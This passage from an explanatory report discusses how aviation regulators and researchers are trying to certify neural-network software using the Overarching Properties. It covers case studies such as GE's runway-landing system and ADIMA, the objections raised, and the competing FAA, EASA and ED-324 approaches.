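Finally, the alarm only signals a failure. A pilot who hears it may be able to take over, but the version without a human needs another way to steer the aircraft. The study's hazard assessment classifies both incorrect steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, so an alarm that turns incorrect steering into loss of steering does not by itself make the landing safe.

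### An argument template, not a completed case

The 2026 study shows how an applicant might structure an argument for a Level A network, but not that the runway system has the three properties. Paul and colleagues state that every premise still needs evidence, and they do not prescribe how to obtain it. They also call their list of failure conditions incomplete, although the Innocuity argument requires the safety assessment to identify every failure condition. When the team scored candidates to choose a system, it gave the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of zero and "publishability" the maximum weight of nine.

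The study ends with five questions for later work:

- How can engineers define an abnormal input well enough to build an effective filter, when the inputs are as complex as images?
- How can they estimate a network's probability of failure, as they do for a conventional sensor?
- Can the arguments make use of methods that explain a network's behavior?
- How can engineers efficiently test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions?
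- What are robust ways to detect a network's failures during operation?

Most of these affect premises the argument needs. If nobody can define an abnormal image, for example, an assessor has no basis for accepting that the filter will block one. The question about failure probability matters especially at Level A, because safety assessments set numerical limits on how often a catastrophic failure may occur.

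GE's arguments also cover only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples with known answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) sketches arguments for systems that learn by trial and error, but gives little detail. It also misstates Innocuity as requiring extra parts to have "no acceptable impact", the opposite of its meaning.

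### Trials on other applications

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024, *ML meets aerospace*) built a smaller system, ADIMA, and tested it on avionics hardware. ADIMA identifies a device plugged into an aircraft computer by measuring the device's electrical behavior. They used colored LEDs for cabin lighting (DAL D) and emergency lighting (DAL A). One network, an autoencoder, checks whether the measurements resemble the training data. If they do, another network identifies the color.

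The tests showed why the first check was necessary. The color network made no mistakes on its training and validation data, but when the researchers connected motors or left the socket empty, it always gave a wrong answer, mostly with complete confidence. The autoencoder rejected the motors. It missed a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one, because this kind of filter can recognize an unfamiliar input only if the measurements look unfamiliar.

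Luettig and colleagues also tried to keep several modules from failing together by using two types of hardware and two measurement methods, and by training separate networks for each method. GE's runway study has no comparable measures, although its three networks are supposed to check one another.

The researchers assessed ADIMA against both EASA's draft guidance for machine learning and the Overarching Properties. They could meet many of EASA's objectives, but those on human factors, ethics and explanations for the crew did not apply because ADIMA does not interact with the crew. Arguing that ADIMA had the properties drew attention to doubts about the evidence. The researchers could not establish that they had listed every relevant operating condition or every kind of device that someone might connect. They also had no numerical measure of whether they had tested enough, and could not be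 sure that they had found all the causes of unintended behavior. They recorded such gaps as defeaters in the argument for the DAL A version.

In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues (2025) compared three publicly available applications and found that the arguments shared some features but needed different strategies. According to Daw and Holloway, who both worked on the study, the argument for a vision-based landing guidance system focused on training data quality, performance measures and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. For an engine monitor, the evidence concerned how well a model that incorporates the engine's physics transfers what it has learned.

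Unlike the others, the collision-avoidance application had a trusted answer to compare with its network's output, because the network imitates a table of maneuvers that engineers have already validated. The researchers combined formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, with safety nets that operate during flight. A runway camera has no validated table to imitate, so its developers must find another way to establish the right answer for images they have never collected.

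## What are the main objections, and have regulators accepted the approach?

The trials on neural networks produced arguments and lists of gaps, but no approved product. Before most of these trials began, people in the industry had questioned whether anyone could act on statements as abstract as the Overarching Properties, whether different assessors would reach the same verdict, and whether the approach would create too much work.

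### Are the properties too abstract?

Hervé Delseny of Airbus, the first-named contributor to the French white paper that called the properties too abstract, took part in the Working Group and had co-written a 2018 paper on a trial of the properties on a small drone. The white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), proposes eight properties of its own for machine learning, including robustness, explainability and data quality. It suggests that an authority might one day approve products partly on the basis of these eight properties, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient.

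Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the same three properties cover technologies that existing standards do not. They also object to treating qualities such as robustness as overarching properties, because a network can be robust and still fail to do what its stakeholders need. They fit robustness and generalization into the three existing properties instead.

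The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since both accept that someone has to turn the three properties into specific demands. Delseny and colleagues see an opportunity to agree on a common set for machine learning. Until the technology matures, Daw and Holloway would have each applicant work out the demands and negotiate them with the authority.

Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies to show that the approach is practical. Six concern conventional software, such as an autopilot and a geofencing system that keeps drones out of forbidden areas. Three concern development tools, and the other five are the battery monitor, ADIMA and the three applications that *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* compares. Daw and Holloway conclude that real and realistic projects "are using the OPs successfully today", but they do not report that an authority approved any of the 14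 products based on its argument. Nobody could fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness for the battery monitor, and the geofencing study applied the properties to a system that already existed.

The case closest to a real approval is QGen, an AdaCore tool that generates code from engineers' models. If an authority qualifies such a tool, developers can rely on its output without repeating certain checks. Daw, Beecher and colleagues reported in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (2021) that Collins Aerospace and AdaCore were seeking qualification at the most demanding level, with FAA oversight. Four years later, Daw and Holloway described the argument in their entry for QGen but did not report whether the tool had been qualified.

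These studies answer the objection that the properties are too abstract for engineers to use at all, but they do not show that an authority would accept the result.

### Can assessors judge possession consistently?

According to Daw and colleagues, authorities worried that the properties don't prescribe a format. One applicant might submit an essay and another a diagram. With submissions coming from many companies around the world, officials could struggle to interpret them and might judge similar products differently.

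The Working Group had first tried to prevent this with evaluation criteria, which it planned to publish in the same document as the properties. Daw and Holloway write that case studies completed in 2018 revealed deficiencies in criteria-based approaches, so the group published the properties alone. They do not list the deficiencies, but it is hard to write criteria that suit every kind of software. Requiring the tests to execute every statement in the code, for example, is useful for an altitude alarm but nearly worthless for a neural network. A criterion broad enough for both, such as "the tests are adequate", leaves the assessor to decide what adequate means.

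Using an argument addresses this because the applicant must say what is adequate for one product, and why. The 2018 drone trial, described in a paper Delseny co-wrote, had already used arguments to define evaluation criteria. But assessors must still use judgment, and the published advice on how to do so is largely untested. Wasson and Holloway acknowledge that they relied on intuition and experience, without results from real case studies, to work out what the eight constraints mean for assessment. Their exercises also assume that an authority has already accepted arguments from the properties as a means of compliance and set the confidence required at each DAL. Without those confidence levels, an assessor cannot answer the last of the guide's four questions, whether the argument justifies saying "yes".

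The size of the argument structure is another problem. Wasson and Holloway count each conclusion, with its reasoning and immediate premises, as one argument. In their experience, people can follow a structure of tens of arguments, or perhaps a few hundred if the writers manage it carefully. Beyond that, reviewers can no longer follow the structure or negotiate over its content. Engineers have built structures with thousands of nodes, but Wasson and Holloway consider using them a different kind of exercise that requires much more maintenance.

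They also warn against resting one conclusion on a long row of premises that point straight to evidence with no reasoning in between. They call this a checklist in graphical form, and say software tools make it easier to produce one quickly. They advise starting by hand, with a small team and a pilot project, before attempting a large argument or automating anything. Both applicants and authorities would need trained people, and in 2022 Wasson and Holloway still listed as open questions which skills each side needed and how to teach them.

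Daw and colleagues propose a library of argument patterns that authorities have approved in advance. GE's reusable arguments for neural networks are an early example, though they don't have that approval. A library would make submissions more alike and quicker to review. But applicants could fill in an approved pattern without asking whether it suits their product, which is part of what the properties were meant to avoid.

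### What a trial on conventional software required

Since the applicant proposes the objectives, the authority must judge both whether they are the right ones and whether the product meets them. Daw and colleagues worked through what this would involve for one component of a drone that steers itself away from obstacles.

The component is an onboard mathematical model that predicts how the drone will move. Engineers already had a more accurate model on the ground, but it needed too much memory and its running time was unpredictable. The onboard version gives up some accuracy to produce its answers on schedule. DO-178C would call for detailed requirements on the model's internal calculations, although the intermediate values don't matter as long as the final predictions are close enough and the program runs safely.

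The team therefore used the ground model as the specification. To show Intent, it argued that the ground model represents the drone accurately, that the flight controls determine how closely the onboard model must match it, and that the requirements cover abnormal inputs, memory and timing. To show Correctness, it would run both models on the same inputs across the full range of flight conditions. Any output outside a conservative margin would need further analysis to show that the drone still behaves safely.

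This is a sensible substitute for requirements that would have given a reviewer very little information, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of the ground model. If that model is wrong about how the drone behaves in a strong gust, for example, the onboard model can match it perfectly and still give the flight controls wrong information. Daw and colleagues anticipate that an evaluator may doubt the ground model's accuracy, so they add arguments about how engineers calibrated and validated it.

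For Innocuity, the team first assumed that the component had no behavior outside its requirements, then looked for defeaters and turned them into premises. One premise is that regression and robustness testing uncover any unexpected behavior that the requirements do not address. Tests can support this premise but cannot guarantee it. Another premise is that the component avoids common sources of unintended behavior, which the team says include machine learning. Daw and colleagues say the argument would remain valid without this second premise, which an applicant with a neural network could not use. Yet they present the onboard model as comparable to machine-learning software because only its overall behavior matters.

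The paper also proposes a procedure for dealing with the authority:

1. The applicant submits a planned argument with its software plan, describing the evidence it intends to produce.
2. The authority responds with rebuttals, and the two sides continue until they agree.
3. The applicant develops the product, keeps the argument under version control and discusses any significant change with the authority.
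4. At the end, the applicant submits the completed argument with the actual evidence, and the authority can raise rebuttals again.

The full argument for this one component contains about 50 linked statements. Most of it is the work of a specialist in argumentation and an experienced certification designee, a person who checks compliance on the authority's behalf. Daw and colleagues expect other companies to need the same pairing while learning the method. They found that engineers used to listing activities ("review the requirements") had to learn to write statements that could be true or false ("the requirements are complete"). The study focused on writing the argument rather than evaluating it, so it provides little evidence about the authority's workload. It also includes no figures for time or cost, so it does not test the claim that the approach could streamline certification.

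Because of these demands, Daw and colleagues recommend hybrid certification, which uses an argument only where existing standards cover part of a system badly or add work without adding safety.

Adjusting an argument to the DAL is a further burden because the Overarching Properties, unlike DO-178C, do not spell out what each level requires. In *Leveling Arguments: Easier Said Than Done* (2023), Daw, Scott Beecher and Holloway compared arguments at DAL A and DAL D for the control system of an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies an aircraft with power. Daw and Holloway later cited this study as evidence that the arguments scale to different levels, though its title suggests that scaling them is difficult.

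### Have regulators accepted the properties?

The FAA appears not to have accepted the Overarching Properties as of July 2026. In 2021, Daw and colleagues hoped that it would eventually issue an advisory circular, the document it uses to announce that it accepts a method. The circular would have offered the properties as an alternative to AC 20-115D, which recognizes DO-178C. Daw and Holloway defended the approach against its doubters in 2025 but cited no circular that accepts it. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were considering the properties "as a foundation for developing an alternate means of compliance". This wording suggests that the FAA had not yet decided whether to build on the properties, and that the means of compliance itself still had to be developed.

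An applicant does not strictly need a circular to use the properties. The US regulation on engine control software, for example, requires an FAA-approved method suited to the criticality of the software's functions, but does not name DO-178C. A company could therefore propose an argument from the properties for a single project. The FAA might reject the argument after months of negotiation, a risk that a company using DO-178C largely avoids.

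EASA explored a similar idea. Delseny and colleagues describe its proposed "abstraction layer" as a set of properties that would sit above DO-178C and DO-254 and apply to any technology or development process. EASA meant to derive these properties from experience with the existing standards. Delseny and colleagues doubted that the layer would be a complete means of compliance for machine learning, and they make the same criticism of the Overarching Properties. Daw and colleagues describe the Working Group as having EASA's support, but supporting the research does not commit the agency to accepting the outcome. Neither Daw and colleagues nor Daw and Holloway give a position for Transport Canada.

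### Competing routes for machine learning

Regulators and standards committees have been developing other ways to approve neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues compared the American and European approaches in 2025 and did not mention the Overarching Properties. The table compares the properties with the alternatives.

| Route | Basis for approval | Criticality covered |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C as it stands | Existing objectives | DAL D, as Dmitriev and colleagues argue |
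| FAA issue paper | Evidence agreed for one project | DAL D in the example below |
| EASA guidance | Objectives for data, training and explainability | Excludes DAL A and B at first |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A development process for machine learning | DAL C and D in the first release |
| Overarching Properties | An argument for the three properties | Any DAL in principle |

In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA favors learning from individual projects, beginning with low-criticality functions and with networks that stop learning before they enter service. The agency and an applicant can record how they have agreed to handle a novel question in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described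 the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out the means of compliance. By 2025, the FAA and Collins had thus agreed on a path to approval for a neural network. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, that path does not involve the Overarching Properties.

EASA has worked in the opposite order, writing general guidance before approving applications. Its 2024 concept paper sets objectives for what it calls learning assurance. One is for the applicant to give numerical limits on how far a network's performance may fall on new data. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025) describes EASA's plan to turn this guidance into a general framework, starting with non-binding material, and then adapt the rules for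 each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward those area-specific requirements by September 2026.

The route most likely to be accepted in both the United States and Europe is a standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a stage for data management, training and model verification before the usual software and hardware work, and initially covers only supervised learning that finishes before the product enters service. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while an undated EUROCAE page lists 31 December 2026. Neither date is evidence that the committee had finished the standard by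 late 2026.

EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA thought the draft concentrated on the development process and gave too little attention to the finished network. The agency wants each applicant to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

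That preference suits the Overarching Properties fairly well, since they also concern the product. An applicant could put the FAA's characteristics into the requirements that Intent covers and use the measurements as evidence for Correctness. The properties also allow evidence about process, so an applicant could name ED-324 as the process required by the first constraint. But if the FAA and EASA both recognize ED-324, a company with a DAL C or D network will have little reason to write its own justification for every objective.

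The properties could be more useful at DAL A and B, which the new standard and EASA's initial guidance leave out. EASA excludes those levels because aviation has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted assurance techniques for its most critical uses. Writing an argument provides neither. GE's argument for the runway system sets out what an applicant would have to show at DAL A, but the applicant would still need techniques that the authority accepts for showing it.
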